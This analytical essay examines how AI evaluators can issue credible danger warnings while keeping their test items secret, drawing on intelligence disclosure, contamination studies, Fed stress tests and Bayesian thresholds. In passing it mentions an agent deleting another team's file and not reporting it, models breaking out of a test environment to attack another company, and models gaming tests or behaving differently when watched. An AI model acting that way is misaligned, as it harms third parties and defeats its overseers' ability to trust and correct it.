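# Issuing credible AI risk warnings without revealing how the danger was detected

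## The problem of a warning that cannot show its evidence

An AI risk warning is a statement, meant to prompt action, that an AI model is or may be dangerous. Such warnings often come from evaluators, the people or organizations inside and outside AI companies that test models for dangerous abilities or behavior. Evaluators may have good reason not to reveal how they found a danger, because a published test can leak into training or help an attacker. But readers who see only the conclusion have little basis for judging it except the evaluator's reputation. Governments have long faced the same problem with secret intelligence about other countries' weapons, and the clearest account of it comes from studies of those cases.

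Suppose a small, outside nonprofit evaluator runs a secret test on a new AI model. The test indicates that the model could give serious help with a dangerous task, such as a step in making a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. The model's developer plans to release it in three weeks. The evaluator wants the developer to fix the model or delay the release, but does not want to reveal the test.

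Four parties matter here, and each has to believe something different before it acts.

The evaluator has to believe its own result before issuing a warning, and a high score can mislead. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, notes that the model may have searched for the answers online or found a solution file left in the test environment. However, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that does the task has shown that it can, but one that fails may only have had a bad prompt, so a warning is easier to support than an all-clear.

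A warning has to convince the developer both that the model has the dangerous ability and that the planned safeguards may not contain it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, when a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer usually adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer can therefore accept that the ability is real, decide that its planned safeguards will contain it, and release on schedule.

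A regulator, meaning a government body with some power over the release, must be confident enough in the finding to defend an order against a company that disputes it. In the United States, a nonprofit with a secret test would find it hard to know in advance what would meet that bar, because the threshold may also be secret. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but is not publishing it. The commentator Gary Marcus, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), describes it as a framework for deciding which models companies can release and says almost nobody knows what is in it. The government's own testing center, CAISSI, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for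 AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an account that its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about that independence.

The public cannot stop the release, but it can prepare for the danger and put pressure on the developer through the press, customers and legislators. To do either, it has to believe that the evaluator is competent and honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. An evaluator that withholds its evidence creates the same problem for its own warning, so the public hears the evaluator and the developer contradict each other and cannot check either claim.

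### From test item to judgment

An evaluation is a set of tasks that an evaluator gives to a model. The International Network sets out the steps. The evaluator first decides why it is testing and defines the ability it wants to measure. It then chooses or writes test items (individual questions or problems) and draws up a protocol that specifies how to word the prompts, which settings to use, and how many attempts (trials) the model gets at each item. Models often do not show their full ability under default settings, so the evaluator adjusts prompts and settings to draw it out, which is called elicitation. A grader then marks the answers. The grader may be a fixed answer key, a human expert with a rubric (a list of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each), or a second AI model. The marks add up to a score.

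Suppose the nonprofit's test has 100 items and the model gets 83 right. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) works through the same figures. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, roughly the range to expect if the evaluator repeated the test with different but similar questions. A rival model that scored 87% might be no better.

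A score becomes a warning only when someone says how high is too high. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks evaluators to state a performance bar and whether it is a "rule-in" bar (a model above it counts as having the ability) or a "rule-out" bar (a model below it counts as lacking it). It also asks whether the evaluator registered the bar before the test, and how human experts scored. If the nonprofit had set a rule-in bar of 70 in advance, the whole interval would be above it.

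Even that does not establish danger, because capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little guidance on how to infer risk from capability. Getting from "83 out of 100" to "serious help with a dangerous task" requires judging that the questions cover the steps where real attackers get stuck, that an attacker could not get the same help from a textbook, and that ordinary users will be able to get the same help from the model as the evaluator did. A biologist might dispute any of these judgments, but would need to see the test questions to do so. Withholding the questions therefore prevents outside criticism where it would do the most good.

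The detection method is whatever the evaluator used to find the danger. In the hypothetical, it is the test items, the prompts, the scoring rules and the software that runs them. In other cases, it could be measurements of the numerical activity inside the model as it produces an answer, or a person, such as an employee of the developer who passed on an internal test result.

### The disclosure dilemma

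When intelligence services keep quiet about how they know something, they are protecting what they call "sources and methods." *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, studies governments that want to expose another state's violation of international rules but hold back for fear of revealing how they found out. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the idea to war crimes, trade and foreign investment.

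In their account, the incrimination benefit is what a government gains by proving a violation or clearing its own name, such as penalties on the violator, an end to the conduct, or deterrence of others. The adaptation cost is the harm it suffers when other actors learn from the disclosure and change their behavior. They call information "sensitive" when spreading it widely would let others adapt in ways that hurt the discloser. A government faces a disclosure dilemma only when disclosure would bring both the benefit and the cost.

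During the Yugoslav wars, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders, who could then return to the killing fields, destroy the mass graves and scatter the evidence. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States greatly strengthened its diplomatic case by showing the United Nations photographs from its U-2 spy planes. Carnegie and Carson quote an internal memorandum from the following March on the drawback: "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future." Even that disclosure was partial. As War on the Rocks recounts, the world learned only later that Washington and London had also relied on Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence.

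Many secrets pose no dilemma. The target may already know about the satellite watching it, and may also lack the money to move its program underground. The information may be too old for anyone to use, or the method may be about to leak anyway. In these cases the government can publish its evidence with little harm. A government that has nothing to gain from exposing a violation faces no dilemma either, because it can stay silent.

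The obvious solution is to publish the conclusion without the details behind it. Intelligence officers call this scrubbing, and the product is a sanitized report. Carnegie and Carson think it usually fails, for two reasons. First, the recipient often needs the missing details. A prosecutor cannot draft an indictment from a summary, and peacekeepers who hear only that someone broke a ceasefire do not know where to look. Second, a government that accuses a rival almost always has a stake in the outcome, so others suspect it of lying, and the missing details might have overcome that suspicion.

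Showing the raw evidence to a few close allies does not help much either, because most of the states a government must persuade are not ones it trusts with secrets. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with intelligence about a hidden nuclear site, but it may need the votes of Ghana and Estonia at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that receives the secret evidence, checks it and publishes only its conclusions. They test the idea mainly on nuclear inspection.

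### What carries over to AI

The nonprofit in the hypothetical faces both halves of the dilemma. If people believe its warning, the developer may fix the model or delay it. If it publishes the test, the developer can train the model to do badly on those questions without removing the underlying ability. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes this as the general danger of letting a developer see an evaluator's methods or metrics, because the score improves on a narrow set of cases while the property the test was meant to measure does not. The trust problem carries over too, because evaluators have funders, reputations and sometimes a cause, which is presumably why the Canadian AI Safety Institute wants them to disclose conflicts of interest. The exceptions also carry over, so an evaluator that found the danger with a well-known public test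 has no method to protect and should publish its evidence.

In other respects the comparison is poor.

Unlike a spy satellite, an outside evaluator usually needs permission from its target. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside tests of advanced models run through an interface the developer controls. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organization METR, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side" (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Some testers said they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. An evaluator that issues a public warning may lose access to the next model, which gives it a reason to stay silent even when its method needs no protection. The method is also less secret than a satellite's, because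 every test item passes through the developer's computers. The developer could record the items there, so it may already have what the evaluator is trying to keep from it.

The nonprofit also has no state authority. Carnegie and Carson's governments can impose sanctions or bring a case before an international body. A private evaluator can only persuade someone else to act, and published findings do not reliably achieve even that. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from November 2026, examined 179 outside findings of significant risk and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider set of 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, and the study counts only responses that a company documented in public and attributed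 to the finding. Still, the figures are a poor omen for a warning that comes with less evidence than those did. (Some evaluators, CAISSI among them, do belong to governments. They are closer to the intelligence case, and they also inherit its suspicion of political motive.)

Despite these two weaknesses, the evaluator can often repeat its test, a large advantage that intelligence services rarely have. A photograph records a site on one day, and the trucks it shows may be gone by the time anyone checks. A model is a file, so unless the developer changes it, the same questions should produce much the same score next week, and somebody else can ask them. If a second run can take place under conditions a skeptic trusts, the skeptic need not take the first result on faith.

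The advantage has limits, because developers update models and change the settings they run under, and access can end when the testing window does. Some findings also concern events, which nobody can rerun. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI but could not query the model involved, as Charnock and colleagues note.

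Another difference helps the evaluator. A developer may not know that its model can do the dangerous task, and may want to know, whereas a state with a hidden reactor already knows that it has one. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says that its member companies use outside assessments to confirm safety claims, add independence and supply expertise that they lack. That account may be self-serving, but in some cases the accused developer will be the first to act on the warning, and an evaluator that treats every developer as a treaty violator will miss those cases.

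### Three things a warning may hide

"Details withheld" can cover quite different material, with different owners and different people who must not see it.

| Withheld matter | In the hypothetical | Kept from | Who may need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detection method | The 100 items, the prompts, the scoring rules | The developer and the public | Whoever checks the finding |
| The hazardous content of the finding | The model's correct answers about the dangerous task | The public | The developer, to build safeguards |
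| The developer's trade secrets | How the developer trained the model, how its safeguards work | Competitors, and so the public | The evaluator and the regulator |

Carnegie and Carson's theory covers the detection method and also trade secrets, since it treats company data as sensitive information alongside intelligence, with rival firms in place of hostile states. It fits hazardous content less well. In their theory, disclosure harms the discloser because others adapt to what they learn, whereas a published recipe for a pathogen endangers everyone, and the evaluator no more than anyone else. An evaluator that considered only its own future tests would give too little weight to this wider danger.

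In practice the categories overlap, most awkwardly when the finding is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it ignores its safeguards. The prompt is both the evaluator's method and a hazard, since anyone who reads it can use it. The evaluator would like to keep its methods from the developer, but the developer cannot fix the flaw without seeing the prompt. The Canadian AI Safety Institute favors telling the developer and withholding the technique from the public, which protects users now but reveals some of the method to the developer.

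Trade secrets raise another difficulty because the evaluator may not be free to decide what to disclose. It may have learned about the model's training or hidden reasoning only under a contract that lets the developer strike passages from the report. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a passage was removed to protect a real secret or to avoid embarrassment. Carnegie and Carson describe a shipbuilding dispute in which South Korea refused to give the European Union its firms' input costs, saying that disclosure would put them at a competitive disadvantage. The Europeans had no way to find out whether this reason was honest or whether the figures would have shown that Korea was breaking the rules. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to give the developer only a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and want the evaluator to say publicly whether any removal is material to its conclusions.

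## Deciding what to withhold and for how long

Every detail that an evaluator withholds makes its warning harder to believe, so the evaluator should be able to say what harm publishing that detail would do. Evaluators usually give three reasons for secrecy: a published test can get into a model's training data by accident, a developer can train a model to pass it, and some of the material would help an attacker. Some of these reasons have stronger evidence than others, and they justify withholding different things for different lengths of time.

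### Contamination

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, which is called contamination, the model may memorize them, and its score is then a poor measure of how it would do on new questions. How much contamination matters depends on how often the test appeared in that text and what kind of answer the test requires.

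Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models did barely better than models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The gain came entirely from memorization, since scores fell back to the level of the uncontaminated models, close to zero, when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

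These results don't establish that an evaluator can tolerate a small leak, such as ten copies of a test, or rescue a leaked test by rewording it. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards, and larger models gained more from any given number of copies. On the other hand, further training on fresh text diluted the effect, and developers of large models do a lot of it.

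Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, got the opposite result on rewording. Singh built 2,048 small programming tasks with four possible answers each, where the right answer depended on an arbitrary fact a model could not work out from the question. Singh then trained two versions of each model on the facts for different halves of the tasks, so for every task one version had seen the answer and the other had not. Guessing would get 25% right. Having seen the answer raised accuracy by 3 to 11 percentage points, and paraphrasing the task barely reduced that gain. After a deeper restructuring, a gain of 3 to 6 points remained.

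The two results probably differ because the models had learned different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' models had memorized long solutions word for word, so a change in the question disrupted their recall. Singh's models had learned a short link between a label and an answer, and the label stayed the same in every version of the task. If the nonprofit's 100 items have short factual answers, they are closer to Singh's case, and rewording them after a leak would not make them safe to reuse.

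Contamination raises a model's scores, and on the nonprofit's test a high score indicates a dangerous ability. A model that had picked up the answers by accident would therefore look more dangerous than it is, though memorized correct answers about making a weapon would still be a concern. Contamination weakens later warnings because a developer could reply that the questions had been online for a year. People usually worry about contamination making a model look safer than it is, which happens on tests where a high score is good, such as tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

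### Training to pass

The risk that a developer will deliberately train on the test is a stronger reason for secrecy, because such training is fast and can raise or lower the score. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned (gave extra training to) a finished model with about seven billion parameters. One version was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples and scored 42% on average. Another was trained on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three full repetitions of six public benchmarks, and scored 53%. On one mathematics benchmark, the second version also beat a version trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples.

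Three passes at the end of training made a large difference, whereas ten copies at the start made almost none in Schaeffer and colleagues' small models. The models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a developer with three weeks before a release would have ample time to fine-tune on a few thousand examples.

All of these experiments raised models' scores, so they do not measure how well training can lower a score, which is the nonprofit's main worry. A developer acting in good faith but in a hurry might add the published questions to its safety training, run them again, see a low score and believe it had fixed the problem. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and published questions are easier to recognize.

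### Hazardous details

Some test material is dangerous regardless of its effect on test scores. A published answer about a pathogen remains dangerous after the test is replaced, so this reason for secrecy has no natural end date. A jailbreak prompt, however, loses most of its danger once the developer has blocked it.

Evaluators can also stretch this reason too far. It justifies withholding the questions, the answer key and the model's correct answers, but not the number of questions, who wrote them or how human experts scored.

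### What evaluators publish now

The Canadian AI Safety Institute says evaluators should publish as much as they can. At a minimum, they should state the test's purpose and method, the exact model version and settings, the limits on what the result shows, and any conflicts of interest. The Institute lists three kinds of material to withhold: safety-critical datasets, findings from adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards) that would help an attacker, and test sets at risk of contamination.

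The institute suggests that, instead of publishing a hazardous dataset, the evaluator describe how it built and checked the dataset and perhaps add synthetic examples that resemble the real ones without the dangerous content. For adversarial findings, the evaluator can give a high-level description after checking that nobody could work out the technique from it.

The institute proposes publishing some items from test sets at risk of contamination and keeping the rest private. The private items act as a control, since a model that does much better on the published ones has probably been trained on them. How many to withhold is an open question, but the institute thinks it has to be a large proportion, because developers can generate similar items from the released ones and train on them. Singh's results support this caution.

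The institute would also vary the detail by reader, giving the least to the public, more to trusted bodies such as governments, and detailed findings to developers where they need them to improve a model's safety. This works well for a jailbreak but badly for the nonprofit's test items, because the developer is the party best placed to exploit them. An evaluator therefore needs to know who would misuse each piece of information, since asking only how sensitive it is would be too vague.

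Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows how much an evaluator can publish while withholding its test items. The security company launched the tracker in December 2026, and it covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the items private "so they stay out of training data" but publishes every result and the method behind it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of the benchmarks, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example Faisal gives, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

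One such example lets a reader judge whether Gray Swan's idea of cheating is reasonable, although a reader cannot check whether the other scenarios are as clear-cut. The spread of scores also helps, because it shows that the test separates models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The secrecy is also only partial, because many outsiders must know some of the attacks. Gray Swan collects them for its tests through public contests, which have produced 8.5 million conversations.

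Some withholding does not protect any detection method. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained in *HELM Safety* that the UK AI Safety Institute had reported results for five language models without naming them. Hiding the names may have spared the developers embarrassment, but it did not keep test items out of training data, and readers could not connect the scores to any product.

### The case against secrecy

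*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the fullest recent argument for openness. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. It concerns loss of control, the danger that AI systems undermine human control or seize it. Cotra's premise is that the science of measuring this risk is immature and has no settled methods. Companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and when a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but they could judge the science for themselves.

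Cotra expects three benefits from this, one of which is common knowledge between companies. Developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from publications, because legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately. They need enough detail to repeat the work on their own systems. A second developer may have a model with the same dangerous ability, and it can't use a warning to check for that ability if the test is left out.

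Another benefit is that scientists outside the companies could join the argument over safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but stand to gain much less from speed, so they would probably strike a different balance between the two. Finally, openness would let people evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether its investigation was any good, and a company can get away with hiring a friendly one. (The same goes for an evaluator that raises alarms too easily.)

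Cotra accepts that investigators cannot publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but left out the prompts and code. Even so, Cotra tells careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine."

That claim is fair for the investigation of an incident, where the evidence is a record of what some AI agents did last July, which later training can't change. But publishing the 100 questions in a reusable test would allow models to be trained on them, making the test unreliable for future use. Cotra's argument is also strongest where experts disagree about how to measure the danger at all. A knowledge test with a threshold set in advance requires less judgment, at least in producing the score. The nonprofit still needs outside critics to assess whether that score indicates danger.

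Security engineers have an older objection. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system, as long as the enemy lacks the key, a short secret that its users can easily change. Engineers now apply the rule well beyond ciphers. Designs leak, because staff leave and enemies capture equipment, and a leaked design is expensive to replace. A secret design also escapes the criticism that would expose its faults. By this rule, an evaluator is in trouble if its test works only while nobody knows how it works, especially since the items normally pass through the developer's own computers. (A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents its operator cannot read, might prevent that.)

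The reply is that a test sample is different from a design. A pollster who questions 1,000 voters can publish the whole method but must keep the names private, because a campaign that had them could win over those 1,000 people and change the poll result without changing the election result. The nonprofit's 100 items are also a sample, drawn from the many questions it could have asked. It can publish how it chooses topics, writes questions and marks answers, and keep only the items secret. On this view the items are the key, and keeping only them secret follows Kerckhoffs's rule.

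The reply is right but incomplete, because test items work less well as secrets than cipher keys do. A cipher key can be replaced at almost no cost, while questions written by expert biologists are expensive. Each released question also helps a developer guess the others, whereas knowing one cipher key doesn't help anyone guess the next.

Some detection methods have no sample to hide, either. Suppose the nonprofit had found the danger by spotting a pattern in the model's internal activity. The secret would then be the method's design, and a developer that learned it might train the pattern away while the ability remained. Kerckhoffs's rule applies fully to such a method. The evaluator may have good reason to keep the design secret for now, but it should expect the design to become known eventually and should not rest its whole case on this method.

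### The Federal Reserve's secret stress tests

The US Federal Reserve has argued with banks over the same question for years. Since the 2008 financial crisis, it has run regular stress tests, which use models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical scenario of severe recession. The results help set how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses.

For a long time the Fed published no details of its stress-test models. According to Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?*, banks in 2016 knew in advance the date of the balance sheet that the Fed would test, but they saw the scenario only after their positions on that date were fixed, and they never saw the models. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes a speech from that year by Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, who warned that full disclosure would let banks "optimize portfolio characteristics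 based on the parameters of the model" and take risks the test did not measure. The same worry applies to AI developers, who could train a model to pass a test if they knew how it worked.

The banks and their allies had several objections. The Financial Services Forum, which represents large banks, suggested that moderately different modeling choices might change the results and said that banks and the public had a right to understand them. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, objected that confidentiality prevented independent checks, so little was known about the models' accuracy. Guynn, in a 2019 paper on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, attacked the idea of gaming, asking whether drivers who average 74.9 when the speed limit is 75 are gaming the limit or obeying it.

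Guynn's question is worth asking an AI evaluator. If the nonprofit publishes a broad list of topics and the developer removes the model's dangerous knowledge of all of them, the developer has done what the warning was meant to achieve. The score is misleading only if it changes while the model's ability stays the same, and a developer can make that happen much more easily with 100 known questions than with a whole subject.

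Secrecy can also make honest institutions too cautious. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, a mathematical paper in the *Journal of Finance*, Leitner and Williams (2023) found that revealing a regulator's models leads banks to game them, while hiding the models can make banks avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. The regulator can fix the second problem by making the test easier, but some disclosure may still be best, for instance when capital shortfalls are not very costly. Similarly, an AI developer that fears failing an unseen biology test might remove knowledge that medical researchers need. But the AI equivalent of a capital shortfall is a model that helps someone build a weapon, which would do great harm, so the case for disclosure is probably weaker.

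The Fed agreed to disclose more in stages. Under rules from 2019, it published some equations and key variables and showed how its models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios, much as an AI evaluator might publish synthetic items. In December 2024 it announced further changes, and industry groups sued it the same month, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In October 2025 the Board voted 6–1 to seek comment on publishing the models for the first time, GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models* reported. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes a statement in which Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, regretted that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable."

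Governor Michael Barr dissented. Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key* quotes his warning that disclosure would make the test "weaker and less credible" and create "illusory comfort." The Board adopted the changes anyway on September 30, 2026, again by 6–1. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board will now invite comment every year on the scenarios and on major model changes, and will average each bank's results over two years. The averaging begins in 2028 so that it uses only models the public has commented on.

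It is too early to know whether Barr was right. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell in the June 2026 test by the smallest amount since 2020. Gaming the test could produce that result, but so could healthier banks or a milder scenario.

The Fed could keep its models secret for so long because banks had to obey the results whether or not they believed them. The nonprofit has no such power, so secrecy is a bigger disadvantage for it. An AI regulator would have the power, but it should expect the companies that bear the cost of a secret test to challenge it in court. The nonprofit can still copy the Fed's old practice of releasing scenarios once banks could no longer use them to adjust their positions.

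### Sorting the nonprofit's evidence

The nonprofit lists each element of its evidence and asks who could exploit it, how quickly it would lose its value once known, how much more credible it would make the warning, and when it can be published. The default is to publish, so if the nonprofit cannot name anyone who could plausibly exploit an element, it releases that element with the warning.

| Element | Who could exploit it | How fast it loses value once known | Belief it would buy | When to release it |
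|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score, its interval and the bar set in advance | Almost nobody | It keeps its value | Some | With the warning |
| Scores of other models and of human experts | Almost nobody | It keeps its value | A good deal, because they show that the test separates strong from weak | With the warning |
| How experts chose topics and wrote and checked the items, in general terms | The developer, by training on the whole subject | Slowly | A good deal among specialists | With the warning |
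| A few harmless synthetic items | The developer, slightly | Slowly | Some, mainly with the public | With the warning |
| The prompts and settings | The developer, and attackers if the prompts defeat safeguards | Quickly | Some, because they show that the test was realistic | To the developer now if it must fix a safeguard, to the public after the fix |
| The 100 items | The developer, and attackers if the items are hazardous | Within days | The most, among biologists | Harmless items once a new set is ready, hazardous ones never in public |
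| The answer key and the model's correct answers | Attackers | The danger does not fade | The most, among biologists | Never in public, only to vetted experts |

Some of these entries are rough. A list of topics may itself be hazardous if it shows which steps are hard, in which case the nonprofit should describe the subject more vaguely. A long series of published scores can also reveal more about a test than a single score does.

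The 100 test items are the hardest case. Publishing them would spoil the retest, after the developer says it has fixed the model, and the tests of later models. It would not change the model's existing score of 83. The nonprofit could therefore show 50 items to the people it most needs to persuade and save the other 50 for the retest.

With only 50 questions left, the estimate would be less precise. If the model got 42 of them right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 71% to 92%, so its lower end would be just above the 70% threshold. With 41 right, the lower end would drop to about 69%, and the nonprofit could no longer say that the whole interval was above the threshold. If it has the resources, the nonprofit should write a second set of questions before it shows anyone the first.

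Most release dates should depend on events. The harmless items can be released once their replacements are ready and the retest is over, and a jailbreak prompt can be released once the developer's fix works. Both also need a deadline, or a developer could keep a prompt secret indefinitely by never fixing the flaw, and an evaluator could keep its items secret by never replacing them. The nonprofit should put these dates in the warning so that readers know when they can check its work and the people writing the questions know that biologists will read them.

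## Calculating how much an unexplained warning should be believed

A regulator who reads the nonprofit's warning can't judge the secret test items behind it, but can still estimate how much to believe it. To do so, the regulator needs to estimate how common dangerous models are, how often the method errs, and how likely this evaluator is to warn without good grounds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these estimates.

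### Bayes' rule for a warning

Suppose that before the warning the regulator saw a 5% chance that the model was dangerous. Statisticians call this starting estimate the prior. Suppose also that the method flags 80% of dangerous models (its hit rate) and 4% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). These figures are illustrative.

Now imagine 1,000 models like this one. Fifty are dangerous, and the method flags 40 of them. The other 950 are harmless, and the method flags 38 of those. Of the 78 flagged models, 40 are dangerous, so the warning raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 51%. As a formula:

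probability of danger after a warning = (prior × hit rate) ÷ [(prior × hit rate) + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

The answer is this low because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by 19 to 1. The method flags a large share of the dangerous models and wrongly flags only one harmless model in 25, but it still produces almost as many false warnings as correct ones.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) does an equivalent calculation with odds. The regulator starts with odds of 1 to 19 and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the ratio is 20, so the odds become 20 to 19. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and Milgrom calls such news neutral. An evaluator that warns about every model has a ratio of 1, so its warnings are neutral news however good its test may be.

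The regulator may suspect that the nonprofit would warn whatever it found, perhaps because a funder wants AI development to slow down. Suppose the chance of this is 10%. A dangerous model would then draw a warning 82% of the time (the 10%, plus 80% of the remaining 90%), and a harmless one 13.6% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 20 to about 6, and the probability of danger after a warning drops to about 24%. The warning should also make the regulator trust the nonprofit less. Evaluators that always warn produce far more warnings than honest ones, so the regulator should now see a 59% chance, up from 10%, that this one would have warned anyway.

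The table starts from the honest case, where the answer was 51%, and varies one estimate at a time.

| Unknown | Range tried | Probability of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% to 20% | 17% to 83% |
| Hit rate | 60% to 100% | 44% to 57% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% to 1% | 30% to 81% |
| Chance that the evaluator would warn regardless | 20% to 0% | 16% to 51% |

The prior has the widest effect, but the regulator can estimate it from public information, such as how similar models have scored. How often a harmless model gets a warning, whether through a mistake in the test or because of the evaluator's motives, is the most important thing the nonprofit's secrecy hides. The hit rate, which is how often a dangerous model gets a warning, matters much less.

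A better test can't make up for doubts about the evaluator's motives. Even if the method caught every dangerous model and never raised a false alarm, a 10% suspicion that the evaluator would warn regardless of the result would limit the probability of danger after a warning to 34%. An honest evaluator using the fallible method gets 51%. A nonprofit with a little spare money should probably spend it on showing that it is honest before improving the test.

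### When the probability is high enough to act

Whether 24% is enough depends on what the regulator would do about it. Weather forecasters have a simple rule that precautions are worth taking when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of acting divided by the harm that acting would avert. Richardson derives it in *Predictability and economic value*. Precautions cost C whether or not the event occurs. Doing nothing costs L if it occurs, so the average cost is the probability times L. Precautions therefore cost less on average when the probability is greater than C/L. Richardson cites an estimate of 0.125 for C/L in gritting winter roads, so a highway authority should send out its trucks when the chance of ice exceeds one in eight.

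Suppose the nonprofit's model would do $2 billion of harm if it is dangerous and the developer releases it unchanged. A ban would avert all of the harm but cost $1 billion in lost benefits, so its threshold is a 50% probability that the model is dangerous. A month's delay would cost $50 million and give the developer time to add safeguards that avert a quarter of the harm, or $500 million, so its threshold is 10%. At 24%, the regulator should order the delay but not the ban.

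At a probability of 51%, the ban just passes its threshold, but the delay is the better choice, with an expected net benefit of about $206 million against $26 million for the ban. The threshold rule compares each measure only with doing nothing. With these figures, the ban beats the delay only when the probability is above 63%.

All of this depends on the estimate of harm. If the model could do $100 billion of damage, the threshold for a ban would be 1%, and a regulator who thought the warning had a 24% chance of being true would have ample reason to impose one. Some disputes that seem to be about an evaluator's credibility are really about the size of the harm. Richardson also notes that the rule assumes that the consequences have a numerical value and that the decision-maker cares only about the average over many cases. Both assumptions are harder to defend when the decision concerns a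 single catastrophe.

The developer also has a higher probability threshold for delaying a release than the regulator does, because it bears most of the cost of a delay but only part of the harm from a dangerous release. The two could agree on a probability of 24% and still disagree about whether to delay. Richardson's solution for weather forecasts is to give everyone a reliable probability and let each user apply their own threshold. An evaluator could do the same by stating a probability instead of just writing "dangerous."

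A delay also allows time for another test. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) give doctors a rule with two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and consider a further test only between the two. The regulator's 24% is in this middle range. Suppose someone the regulator fully trusts runs another test with the same error rates. If it flags the model, the probability rises to 86%, well into the range where a ban is best. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 6%, too low to justify even a further delay. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent. If the tests share a flaw, such as questions whose answers are in standard textbooks, the second result adds little information.

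The evaluator must also choose how likely a danger has to be before it issues a warning. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, calculate this threshold for the shepherd boy in the fable. Answering a call costs six villagers $10 each in lost work, or $60 in total, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 altogether. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should shout at a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to 90% of his alarms might then be false. They suggest his mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. When they assume that people respond less as false alarms become more common, and that responding costs little, the best threshold in their simplest case rises to about 58%. Real records of false alarms are a better guide than their formula to how quickly an audience stops listening. But the formula shows why an evaluator that issues only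 yes-or-no warnings has to guess how its audience will react to false alarms, which is another reason to give a probability.

### What words alone can convey

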